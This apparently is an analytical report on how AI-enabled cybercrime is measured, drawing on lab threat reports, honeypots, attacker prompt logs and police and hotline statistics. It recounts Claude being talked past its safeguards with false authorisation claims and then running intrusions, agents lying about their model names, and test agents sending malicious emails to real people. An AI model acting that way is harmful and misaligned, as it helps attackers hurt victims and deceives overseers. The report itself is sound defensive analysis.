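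The evidence for AI use was mostly code style. The script had detailed help menus, textbook formatting and many comments that read like teaching material. The most telling clue was a comment that gave the flaw a score on CVSS, a standard scale for the severity of software flaws. Google concluded that a model had made the score up. Nobody could have published a score for a flaw that the tool's maker did not know about, and a criminal has little reason to rate an exploit for their own use.

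Google said it had "high confidence" that the attacker had used a model to help both find the flaw and exploit it. The comments are much better evidence that a model helped exploit the flaw than that it helped find it. A person could have found the flaw, described it to a chatbot and asked for a script, and the script would probably have looked much the same.

The argument that AI helped find the flaw depends more on the type of flaw. The tool's developers had built in an assumption about what to trust, which contradicted their own rule that users must pass a second check. Automated scanners that look for crashes and unsafe input tend to miss such errors because the program runs as written. Google argues that language models are good at spotting these errors because the models can compare what code does with what its developers seem to have intended. Experienced human reviewers can do this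 too, so the type of flaw makes discovery by AI plausible but does not prove it.

Google does not believe the attacker used its Gemini models, but gives no reason. It may have searched its records of Gemini requests and found nothing similar. The script's style is weak evidence of which model wrote it, since models from many companies write heavily commented Python. Without the model's name, outsiders cannot check whether its developer had predicted from tests that it could help with such an exploit.

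The case falls well short of OpenAI's Critical threshold, which describes exploiting many hardened systems without human involvement. Google found one exploit for one tool, and it worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password. The public evidence also doesn't show how much of the work people did. The case is still fairly good evidence that, by the spring of 2026, some criminals had access to a model that could contribute to a zero-day. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of this on forums up to the end of 2025, but their data reveal little about organised groups like the one in this case.

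### Malware that queries a model

If malware contacts a model while it runs, investigators can read the prompt and see which company's model it uses, so they do not have to rely on code style. Google has described several such programs. PROMPTFLUX requests code from Gemini to change itself and avoid detection. HONESTCUE, which Google first saw in September 2025, requests code from Gemini that downloads and runs a second piece of malware. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that the security company ESET discovered, sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and receives instructions on where to tap or swipe.

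These programs show that some criminals are building AI into malware, but they are poor evidence that many are. Google saw many slightly different versions of HONESTCUE, which a single user had uploaded to VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, possibly to see whether antivirus programs would catch them. The Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that one person or a small group was probably testing an early version. Counting the samples would have suggested a growing trend, even though there may have been only one developer.

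PROMPTSPY is more advanced because its operators can give it new goals without rewriting the program. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its official app store. The malware used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model from 2025, so it doesn't show what criminals could do with the most capable models.

Google's descriptions of this malware have varied. In November 2025, the Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were deploying AI-enabled malware "in active operations". In a summary published the same day, Google (2025) described the attackers as experimenting. By February 2026, the group called these programs proofs of concept and early indicators of what might follow. In May, it described PROMPTSPY as a sign of a shift towards autonomous attacks. These descriptions are compatible if a few attackers are trying unfinished tools on real victims, but they give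 different impressions of how common the tools are.

Attackers also have good reasons not to build malware that queries a model. The queries leave a record with the AI company, and the malware may stop working if the company closes the account. Such malware could therefore remain rare even if most malware authors used AI, because they can get a model's help beforehand and distribute an ordinary program.

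Suspected Russian attackers used two malicious programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain large amounts of harmless code that Google believes a model wrote to disguise their purpose. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places. Comments left in CANFAIL describe some of its code as unused, which is unusually direct evidence that the attacker asked for filler code.

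### Prompt logs from attackers' machines

The strongest evidence comes from attackers' mistakes. In July 2026, Unit 42 reported on a Chinese-speaking attacker who used a DeepSeek model through Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a model run commands and use other tools. The agent responded to a command from the attacker by starting a file server in the wrong folder. This exposed the attacker's exploit scripts and target lists, along with the agent's session logs, to anyone who found the server.

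Unit 42 could recover no further instructions to the agent from one session in May. The logs show that the agent tried a known flaw in one program and gave up when it could find no server with the necessary settings. It then compared ten families of software and chose a more widely used program, which had 25,209 exposed servers in China alone. It checked about 40 of them and found three running vulnerable versions, but could not break in because they required a login.

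The attacker had more success with conventional methods, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 stresses that the agent's attempts narrowly failed and that it did hundreds of hours' worth of target research in minutes. But the only confirmed harm came from campaigns that Unit 42 classed as manual. AI may have contributed to these too. The attacker had given OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, access to the folders used to develop exploits, and had set it not to keep local records.

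A single exposed server cannot show how typical its owner was, but *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) examines prompt logs from a range of attackers. Biasini and five colleagues at Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence team, describe their collection as "a significant corpus" of files from machines that ran tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers accidentally exposed the material online.

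The team found three main uses. Some people had models write malware, some used them to run criminal operations on a larger scale, and many used them to look for software flaws. The last group included people seeking bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of flaws. Bug bounty work is often legal, so even a complete prompt log may not show whether its owner was a criminal.

Safeguards did little to stop the people in the sample. Most told the model that they had permission, and it complied. One person whose model refused switched to an uncensored one, which provided the help. Another model objected to helping someone who ran attacks that flood websites with traffic, but only after the tools were ready. These cases are hard to reconcile with the forum members who pay extra for less restricted accounts. The two sources may overrepresent different people, because those who get help keep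 using a model and appear more often in its logs, while those it refuses complain on forums.

Results depended heavily on skill. Beginners could produce working malware, but it did little and they could not improve it. Experts got sophisticated tools. Hughes and colleagues saw the same pattern on forums. The logs strengthen that finding because they record what people did, not just what they chose to describe in posts.

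The logs do not measure uplift, and the sample is clearly biased toward people careless enough to expose their files. It probably missed the most careful attackers. Axios reports that hackers mostly used closed models, but this is weak evidence of what attackers prefer because the team was studying tools that usually connect to such models.

### Decoys for AI agents

Researchers can set up honeypots, deliberately vulnerable decoy computers, and record what attacks them, rather than wait for attackers to make mistakes. Reworr and Volkov built one to detect AI agents for Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI risks. They placed it at ten internet addresses in various countries, under names that suggested sensitive systems.

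The decoy hid instructions for language models in places such as its login message. An ordinary bot would ignore these, but an AI agent might follow them. A person might follow them too, so the researchers also looked at timing. They called a visitor a potential agent if it followed the instructions, and a confirmed agent if it also replied as quickly as the AI agents in their own tests. One visitor followed the instructions but often took more than 10 seconds between commands, which suggested it was a person.

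The decoy recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight potential AI agents in about three months. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a post about the project with slightly earlier figures, counted only one of the eight as confirmed. By December 2025, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* web page showed 16,629,593 interactions and 14 potential agents, three of them confirmed.

That is about one confirmed agent for every 5.5 million interactions, but interactions are a poor measure of how many attackers there are. A single internet address accounted for 156,368 of them, while all 14 potential agents came from seven addresses. *Hunting for AI Hackers* inferred from the low share that only Rogers's first group, the "innovators", had taken up AI hacking. Rogers counted adopters rather than interactions, however, and a few bots that try passwords all day can make AI's share of interactions tiny even if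 many attackers use it. The decoy also imitated only SSH, a common way to log in to servers remotely, so it would miss an agent sent to attack a particular company.

Hidden instructions have also become less dependable for detecting AI agents. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) tested them on five recent models, asking each agent to identify its model. No agent gave its model's real name in any of the 30 runs. In the 21 runs where nothing else had revealed the decoy, every agent recognised the request as an attempt to manipulate it, and in 12 of those runs the agent then called the machine a trap. The agents still sent 27 replies across the 30 runs, so hidden instructions can sometimes reveal that an agent is present, but they may also warn its owner.

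The team instead makes the question look like a normal part of the service. Their decoys hold fake passwords and keys, which visitors can get only by naming their AI model and writing something, such as a record of planned maintenance. The researchers can then identify the model from the name it gives or, if that is missing or implausible, from its writing style. On two decoys, this method identified the correct model out of 15 in at least 90% of runs.

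The model name an agent gives can be badly misleading on its own. In 32% of runs, the agent gave at least one false name, often that of an older model no longer in service. On one decoy, 13 of the 15 models falsely claimed at some point to be Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A defender who believed the first model name the agent gave would have been right in 76% of runs, and might have blamed Anthropic for some of the rest. Ignoring a list of common false names raised the accuracy to 89%.

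Attackers can also tell their agents to give a false model name. When the researchers did this with six models, the agents gave the false name in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of the names fell from 95% to 8%. Writing style still identified the correct model 77% of the time. That figure is probably optimistic, because the program that compared the writing already had samples from all six models doing similar work. In the main tests, with 15 models, style alone identified the correct model in only about half of runs.

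Reliable identification would show which model was used in Google's zero-day case, where nobody has publicly named it. It would also let analysts see how soon attackers adopt a new open-weight model and compare its behavior in real attacks with its test results. A small first deployment on the internet has already caught real attackers, including one using DeepSeek-V4.1, which was not among the 15 models tested. Pasquini and colleagues call such findings sparse and give no total, so they provide no 2026 count to compare with Palisade's.

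Other decoys have recorded larger numbers of attacks, but those attacks may not have used AI. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on the security company's decoy AI servers, which ordinary bots can carry out. Zenity also found attackers taking over exposed AI services to run their own agents against other targets. These attacks appear to come from the service's owner, who may not know about them.

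Some agents that attack real systems do not belong to criminals. During an AISI evaluation, agents acted against real people, and one sent targeted emails with malicious content to persuade the recipients to accept changes to their code. The recipients would have had little way of knowing that the emails came from a government safety test. Simon Willison pointed out that AISI had deliberately turned off the developer's cyber safeguards.

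## What AI labs see in their own logs

Traces in a victim's network rarely show which model an attacker used or what they asked it to do. The company that hosts the model logs both, and its logs may reveal an attack while the attacker is still preparing it. Outsiders cannot inspect these logs, so they rely on the cases that each company finds and decides to publish.

### From a suspicious request to a ban

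Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* web page lists four sources of leads: automated detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. The automated tools include classifiers, which can screen far more conversations than people could read. Their main difficulty is that many criminals' requests look innocent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating text or changing code, that could be harmless or abusive depending on the context.

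ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests from one Russian-speaking malware developer, so nearly all of the developer's requests were for separate pieces of code, probably to be assembled elsewhere. Single requests like these reveal little, so OpenAI looks for patterns in users' behavior over time. This developer kept returning to the same code in different conversations, which suggested steady work on a product.

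Investigators also look outside the logs. In this case, they found the account holders posting evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminals. In another, they found reports that someone had sent phishing messages from the email address behind a ChatGPT account. Matches like these help distinguish criminals from security testers.

Some investigations start with information from outside the lab. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking operator who used Claude to produce propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic found the account after the research group All Eyes on Wagner contacted the company. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the company found many accounts belonging to fraudulent North Korean remote workers through public reporting and its intelligence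 partners. Anthropic's own tools had evidently not caught everything, but a few examples are not enough to estimate how much they miss.

Once investigators understand a case, the company bans the accounts and tries to make similar misuse easier to detect. After an extortion case in 2025, Anthropic started developing a classifier for that type of activity and a second detection method for routine use. It also gave partners technical indicators (details such as internet addresses and domain names that help defenders recognise an attacker). Each new classifier changes which cases the company finds, so a rise in detected misuse may partly reflect better detection.

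### What the companies publish

OpenAI has published threat reports since February 2024, and by October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of accounts. It used to gather most cases into large reports, but it published at least four shorter ones between early August and early October 2026. The first was about a Cambodian scam operation, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) followed on August 25. The latest, *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, came out on October 8 and covers Russian and Iranian influence campaigns.

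The remaining report, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, concerns distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to the campaign. None of the four reports was mainly about hacking. OpenAI's February collection, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), also lists no malware case in its contents. OpenAI may have chosen to write about other subjects, so this is poor evidence that hackers had stopped using ChatGPT.

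*Insights from the 2026 Microsoft Digital Defense Report* (Cox, 2026) introduced the latest edition of Microsoft's annual report on October 1. The edition covers July 2025 to June 2026. Microsoft (2026) says it processes more than 165 trillion security signals and screens 5.2 billion emails a day. This data can show which attacks reach Microsoft's customers, but it generally can't show what attackers asked a model to do.

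Microsoft also reports on individual campaigns. In July 2026, it described CaptiveCrunch, a method of stealing data and delivering malware through hotel Wi-Fi. In September, Anthropic reported that a Russian espionage group had used the same method and relied on Claude throughout its operations. The two companies had seen different parts of the same activity.

| Company | How often it reports | What it covers | Figures and technical details |
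|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March, August and November 2025, then June and September 2026 | Mostly notable cases, plus one study of many accounts | No indicators in November 2025; internet addresses and domains in September 2026 |
| OpenAI | Every few months at first, more often since August 2026 | Scams, influence campaigns, hacking and distillation | Over 40 networks by October 2025; gave partners indicators from its hacking cases |
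| Google | November 2025, February 2026 and May 2026 | Misuse of Gemini, along with malware and attacks found elsewhere | Names malware and explains how it uses models |
| Microsoft | Every year, plus reports on single campaigns | Attacks seen across its products and services | Very large totals of signals, emails and blocked files |

These publications are much better evidence that a type of misuse exists than of how common it is. Anthropic states that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to carry them out. This estimate is a ratio, so it would stay the same if both uses grew tenfold.

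Companies can count some kinds of misuse precisely. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges with Claude in a distillation campaign that it attributes to Alibaba. Distillation involves huge numbers of similar requests, which are probably easier to count than hackers' varied requests.

### Anthropic's 2025 reports and GTG-1002

Anthropic's first threat report, in March 2025, described a company that sold political influence campaigns. OpenAI later linked this operation to one it had disrupted the year before. By August, Anthropic was reporting that criminals had moved from asking Claude for advice to having it carry out attacks.

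The main August case involved an extortionist who may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals and emergency services. The attacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to scan for vulnerable systems, steal passwords and copy data, and told Claude in standing instructions that this was authorised security testing. Claude also studied victims' finances to suggest ransom amounts and wrote the ransom notes, which demanded between $75,000 and $500,000. Anthropic called this "vibe hacking" because the attacker set general goals and left many of the decisions to the model.

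In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a larger campaign and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002 (GTG stands for "generative threat group"). The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms only a handful of successful intrusions.

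The attackers built a program that gave Claude Code control of ordinary open-source hacking tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. The program split each attack into small tasks and assigned them to several copies of Claude. Each task could pass for routine security work, and the attackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms.

A person started each attack by entering a target, and Claude then mapped the target's systems and looked for weaknesses. In one example, it found a flaw that let an outsider make a server send requests on their behalf. Claude wrote and tested an exploit, then used it after a person approved. Claude worked for one to four hours, and the person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings.

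After breaking in, Claude collected passwords and tested which other systems they opened. In one example of data theft, it spent two to six hours copying account records, creating a hidden account for later access and sorting the stolen data by its intelligence value. A person needed 5 to 20 minutes to check the results and decide what to take. Claude also kept detailed notes, so the attackers could resume after a break. They seem to have passed their access to other teams once they had what they wanted.

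Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In its shorter summary, it puts human involvement at perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. The company based the percentage on the pace, volume and pattern of activity, but doesn't explain how it combined them. The percentage may also be a poor measure of who supplied the skill, because choosing a valuable target takes one decision, while scanning it can take thousands of requests.

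The summary originally said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". Claude reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considers this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

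Over ten days, Anthropic mapped the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, and notified the authorities and some of the affected organisations. It then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began work on earlier detection. It published the case on November 13, about two months after detecting it.

Anthropic could read the requests and Claude's replies, so this case is stronger evidence of an AI-run attack than investigators usually have. It is less clear whether attackers were using other companies' models in the same way. Anthropic thought the case probably reflected how attackers used all frontier models, although it could see only Claude. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported finding no evidence that its models gave attackers new offensive capabilities.

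Both findings can be correct. GTG-1002 mostly used existing tools with much less human labour, and OpenAI might not have counted that as a new capability. Also, in OpenAI's main malware case, ChatGPT wrote code that people ran elsewhere, whereas Claude Code could run commands itself.

### How far the method had spread by September 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic was claiming that GTG-1002's operating model had "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". Its new report covers accounts it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In the hacking cases, spies, extortionists and a political activist used AI agents to different degrees.

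The Russian espionage group behind the hotel Wi-Fi attacks targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents monitored whether security products recognised its malware and kept rewriting it until none did, but people still chose each target. An extortionist linked to ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for large data thefts, relied more heavily on agents. Starting from a software provider, the extortionist stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, and Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all the work.

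The activist worked alone, attacked 42 political parties, media outlets and other organisations, and broke into at least 14. With Claude's help, the activist wrote an exploit for a previously undocumented way to take over WordPress websites. The exploit worked on at least four sites.

A Chinese-speaking espionage group had AI agents search security products and network equipment for flaws around the clock. The agents took software apart, suggested possible flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on copies in a lab. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

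Of Anthropic's cases, this one is the most directly relevant to capability thresholds. It suggests that publicly available models were already contributing to zero-day research, although the "possible" zero-days may not work. Two of the attackers were computing students, and one of them had interned at a security company, so the attackers were not complete beginners.

The cases support the claim about every class of attacker fairly well if it is taken literally, since it then requires only one example in each class. They do not show that most attackers in any class work this way. Anthropic selected unusual cases, and even among these, people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. Its advice to assume that any motivated attacker has these abilities may be sensible for defenders, but the cases do not show that every such attacker has them.

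Free software helps explain how the method could spread without much trade on forums. Several of the attackers used public programs such as PentAGI, which provide much of the software needed to run attacks with AI agents. Hughes and colleagues noted the lack of a forum market in such agents at the end of 2025, but this is less reassuring if attackers can download similar tools for free.

Stolen access also makes the logs harder to interpret. The activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on other people's API keys, mixing the campaign's requests with the owners' own. An AI company may therefore count one attacker several times, or fail to notice that a customer and a criminal are sharing an account.

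The misuse cases, which also cover fraud and biology, involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one, a case of distillation, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. It appears to be an attempt by the Chinese company Zhipu to extract cyber abilities from Fable. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up because of Fable's safeguards. Its employees switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker protections.

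This suggests that Fable's safeguards had some effect, but they diverted Zhipu and did not end its campaign. The lack of other cases is weaker evidence, because Fable was available for only part of the period, the public had no access to Mythos, and Anthropic could have missed some misuse.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each user had done and matched it to attack techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations.

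Most users wanted help preparing attacks. About 67% used Claude to develop malware, but only 6.5% used it for lateral movement, which means moving between systems inside a victim's network. Anthropic gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, and users who sought help with lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The scoring method may partly explain this difference, because Anthropic says lateral movement carries some of the highest weight in the score.

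The risk score is the sum of three parts: the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero in one makes the total zero. Anthropic wanted to keep cases where one part was missing or unclear, such as a beginner who might accidentally create an exploit that spreads by itself. If the three parts were 0, 30 and 25, the score would be 55 instead of 0.

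Adding the parts makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate, but it makes the total harder to interpret. A known criminal who got little help from Claude might score 35, 5 and 15, which also comes to 55. A rise in average scores could therefore mean that Claude was giving more help, that more dangerous people were using it, or that the possible damage had grown. Guru and colleagues say the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

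The number of techniques an account used was a poor way to identify the most dangerous attackers. Its correlation with the risk score was 0.27, so it accounted for only about 7% of the variation in risk. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 and used 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The median account used 16.

A count of the techniques someone used doesn't show whether Claude carried them out itself or linked them into a complete attack. GTG-1002 stood out because its program let Claude do both with little supervision. ATT&CK has no entry for this kind of coordination. A company that flagged every account using 30 or more techniques would catch GTG-1002 along with dozens of less dangerous users.

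The study's best-known result is that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues infer that attackers are moving towards more dangerous uses of AI. They concede that better detection may have contributed, and the timing suggests it did. The second half began around September 2025, when Anthropic had just started developing its classifier for "vibe hacking", and Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers again after GTG-1002. In the second half, it was therefore probably better at finding the kinds of attack that get high scores.

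The selection of accounts could also have affected the result. The researchers included only accounts with enough detail to match to ATT&CK, and 80% of these had misused Claude Code. A coding agent that runs commands leaves a fuller record than a short chat, so the sample may overrepresent people who let Claude act for them. Later accounts might also look more dangerous if their records were more detailed, but the median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, which is some evidence against a large change in detail.

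The percentages may also exaggerate how far scores moved. About a third of accounts were above the boundary between low and medium risk in one half and just over 50% in the other, so the boundary must lie near the middle of the scores, and many accounts were probably close to it. If scores in both halves followed bell curves of the same width, a rise of about 0.6 standard deviations would explain the whole change.

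Anthropic also released more capable models during the year. If the same kinds of people got more dangerous help from newer models, the trend would be a real sign of greater uplift and useful for early warning, even if criminals' habits had not changed. Comparing accounts by model could help separate these explanations.

The study also says that a growing number of people use AI for cyberattacks, but percentages cannot show this without the totals behind them. Anthropic does not say how many accounts it banned in total or how many of the 832 fell in each half. If 600 were in the first half and 232 in the second, the number rated medium risk or higher would have fallen from 201 to 130, even though their share rose as reported. The total number of Claude users also matters, since misuse could increase simply because more people use Claude.

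Some evidence for a trend does not depend on the risk score. Observations of users mapping accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9% and those of automated data theft rose by 6.2%, while those of phishing fell by 8.6%. These changes fit a move towards work inside victims' networks, but they come from the same selected accounts. The study is good evidence that some attackers use Claude for this work, but weak evidence of how quickly their number is growing. A stronger test would apply one version of the classifiers to random samples of activity from both periods and report the results as a share of all use.

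### Disclosure or marketing?

Critics say that misuse reports serve as marketing. When Anthropic describes Claude doing the work of a team of hackers, it also advertises how capable Claude is. The GTG-1002 report also recommended that security teams use AI, which Anthropic sells, for defence. It contained no technical indicators, so other companies could not use it to search their own records for the attackers.

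Anthropic also says it publishes because it has a responsibility to disclose misuse and wants to help companies, governments and researchers defend themselves. It argues that it keeps developing models that attackers can use because defenders need the same abilities. It adds that its investigators used Claude to analyse the large amount of data from the GTG-1002 case.

A commercial motive could affect which cases a company publishes and how it describes them, even if the reports are true. Companies want their models to seem both powerful and safe, so they could exaggerate or play down what the models did. Anthropic emphasised how much Claude had done, while OpenAI emphasised that its models refused malicious requests and added no new capabilities. Both also published unflattering details. For example, Anthropic admitted that Claude invented results and that attackers had fooled it with a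 cover story.

Some evidence suggests that the reports are useful to others. OpenAI credited Anthropic's "timely and detailed reporting" with helping it connect the influence operation from March 2025 to its own earlier case. The indicators in Anthropic's September 2026 report allow other defenders to look for the same attackers. Those defenders can confirm that an internet address took part in an attack, but they can't confirm what Claude did without Anthropic's logs.

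## Police, complaint and hotline reports

An AI company's logs can show what a criminal asked a model to do, but seldom what happened to the victim. Police forces, complaint centres and hotlines usually hear about the harm first, and often cannot then determine whether AI was involved.

### How a crime becomes a statistic

A crime enters the official figures only if somebody notices it. People who put money into a fake investment site may believe for months that their money is growing. Even after they discover the fraud, they may never learn whether a person or a model wrote the messages that persuaded them. AI is easier to suspect in a cloned voice or fake video than in a well-written email, so complaints that mention AI probably overrepresent cloned voices and fake videos.

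Victims then have to report the crime, and many don't because they are too embarrassed or expect nothing to come of it. People often quote an estimate that about 15% of cybercrime reaches law enforcement, but the figure is hard to trace to any original measurement. A single rate would also hide large differences between victims, such as a hospital that cannot conceal a ransomware attack and a pensioner who has lost money to a romance scam.

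Whoever receives the report must also record that AI was involved. Whether they do may depend on a box on a form, a word in the victim's account or an analyst's judgment, and a change in any of these can alter the figures even if crime has not changed. A new law can have the same effect. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which receives reports of child sexual exploitation from the American public and technology companies. The CyberTipline received 323% more reports of child sex trafficking in 2025 than in 2024. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* links the rise to a 2024 law that requires companies to report such cases.

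Compiling and publishing the figures takes longer still. The FBI published its 2025 figures in April 2026, so a fraud reported in January 2025 took about 15 months to appear in them.

### AI in police figures for 2025

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) gave separate figures for AI for the first time in its report on 2025. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, 22,364 complaints referred to AI, with losses of more than $893 million. These complaints made up 2.2% of the 1,008,597 IC3 received and 4.3% of the $20.877 billion in reported losses.

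The average loss was about $40,000 in complaints that mentioned AI and about $21,000 in all complaints. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI losses, or about 71%, compared with about 41% of losses overall. Investment scams tend to be expensive for victims whether or not the criminals use AI, so the higher average does not mean that AI makes a fraud twice as lucrative.

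The FBI warned that its AI figures might be too low, and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". It probably is a floor for frauds in which criminals used AI, since most victims cannot recognise it. It is less clearly a floor for losses that AI caused. Some victims may wrongly suspect AI, and others may mention it because a fake investment scheme promised profits from AI trading software. Even when criminals did use AI, they might have stolen the same amount without it. Dividing $893 million by the 15% reporting rate would give a weak estimate of about $6 billion, because the rate is unreliable and the count is uncertain.

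The FBI has only one year of these figures, which is not enough to show a trend. If AI complaints rise next year, part of the reason may be that more victims have heard of AI fraud.

European and British agencies also publish assessments, in which analysts combine police intelligence with other evidence. The *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2025), from the EU police agency Europol, draws on contributions from EU countries, partner countries, companies and academics. Europol's internet crime assessment, *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), lists AI in its subtitle as expanding cybercrime, along with encryption and proxies, which are servers that hide where a user is connecting from. This assessment came out on April 28 and covers developments in 2025 (Riehle, *IOCTA 2026*, 2026).

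The National Crime Agency's *National Strategic Assessment 2026* (2026) also mainly uses intelligence from January to December 2025. The agency, which leads Britain's fight against organised crime, says that criminal groups increasingly use AI-enabled tools, among other technology, to find victims and outsource work. Britain's National Assessment Centre reached a similar conclusion about fraudsters and generative AI. These agencies have access to intelligence that outsiders lack, so their agreement is some evidence that they are right. But "increasingly" gives only the direction of the change, not its size. The word would fit a rise from a thousand AI-enabled frauds one year to eleven hundred the next, or to a hundred thousand.

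### Abuse imagery on a dark-web forum

The best evidence from these sources concerns AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which Dupont and colleagues left out of their forum study. Most of this evidence comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove abuse imagery from the internet. The IWF has legal permission to search for such imagery, and its trained analysts grade what they find under British law.

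IWF analysts first saw AI-generated abuse images in spring 2023, according to IWF's *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023). A guide to making them from early that year spread widely on dark-web forums, so some offenders probably had a working method before the analysts saw the images. The charity began logging the images in June. By July 18, it had investigated 29 reports in five weeks, confirmed seven and called on the prime minister to act (IWF, 2023).

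The analysts then collected all the AI-generated images they could find from one month on one dark-web forum. They picked out the 11,108 most likely to be criminal, and twelve analysts spent 87.5 hours grading them, or about 28 seconds per image. They returned to the same forum six months later for the IWF's 2024 report on AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM), *AI CSAM Report Update*.

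| | September 2023 | March–April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated images posted | 20,254 | 13,906 |
| Criminal images that look like photographs | 2,562 | 2,985 |
| Criminal images that do not, such as cartoons | 416 | 527 |
| Share of the photographic ones in the most severe legal category | 22% | 32% |
| AI-generated videos posted | 0 | 9 |
| Views of AI threads started in the period | 261,920 | 319,141 |

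The number of images posted fell by almost a third, while the number of criminal ones rose by 18%. Someone who counted only the images posted would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. The comparison is not exact, because the analysts graded every unique image in the second study but only a selection in the first. A few regular members of the forum also posted large batches, so one person joining or leaving could have changed the totals noticeably.

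British law treats an image more severely if it appears to be a photograph, which gave IWF analysts a fixed test of realism. About 86% of the criminal images passed the test in September 2023, when the IWF first used it, and 85% passed six months later. From the start, the test could therefore show little further improvement in realism.

The severity of the images was more informative. Early models struggled to depict several people interacting, so the rise in the most severe category suggested to the IWF that offenders were getting better at generating complex scenes. Technical progress is a more likely explanation for the rise than a change in what the forum's members wanted, because videos had also begun to appear.

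### How the counts changed up to 2026

In 2023, the IWF predicted that realistic AI-generated video would eventually become commonplace. In July 2024, it described the first fully synthetic videos its analysts had seen, which flickered and were obviously fake. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (March 2026) reported that realistic videos had become commonplace. Its analysts recorded 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025.

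Other counts from the same hotline rose much less. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives 491 reports containing realistic AI imagery in 2025, up from 193 in 2024. A report usually concerns a web page, which may hold one image or hundreds. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) gives 8,029 realistic AI images and videos, up 14%. If both years' totals cover the same kinds of material, still images must have fallen by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600.

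One hotline's data for one year can show a rise of 14%, 154% or 26,385%, depending on what is counted. The videos matter most for early warning because they were almost absent a year earlier and making them required a new ability. The 26,385% figure is not very informative, since even a small increase from 13 videos produces a large percentage.

In 2024, the IWF called the growth of AI-generated content "gradual and not exponential", but the foreword to its 2026 report says that the volume and severity of AI imagery have grown exponentially since October 2023. Growth has continued. An October 2026 news item on the page for IWF's *AI-created child sexual abuse images ‘threaten to overwhelm internet’* reports that the charity found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

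Reports from children themselves have also risen. Report Remove is a service that helps young people in Britain get sexual images of themselves taken down. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* states that in the first half of 2026, the service received 420 reports involving images the children believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI.

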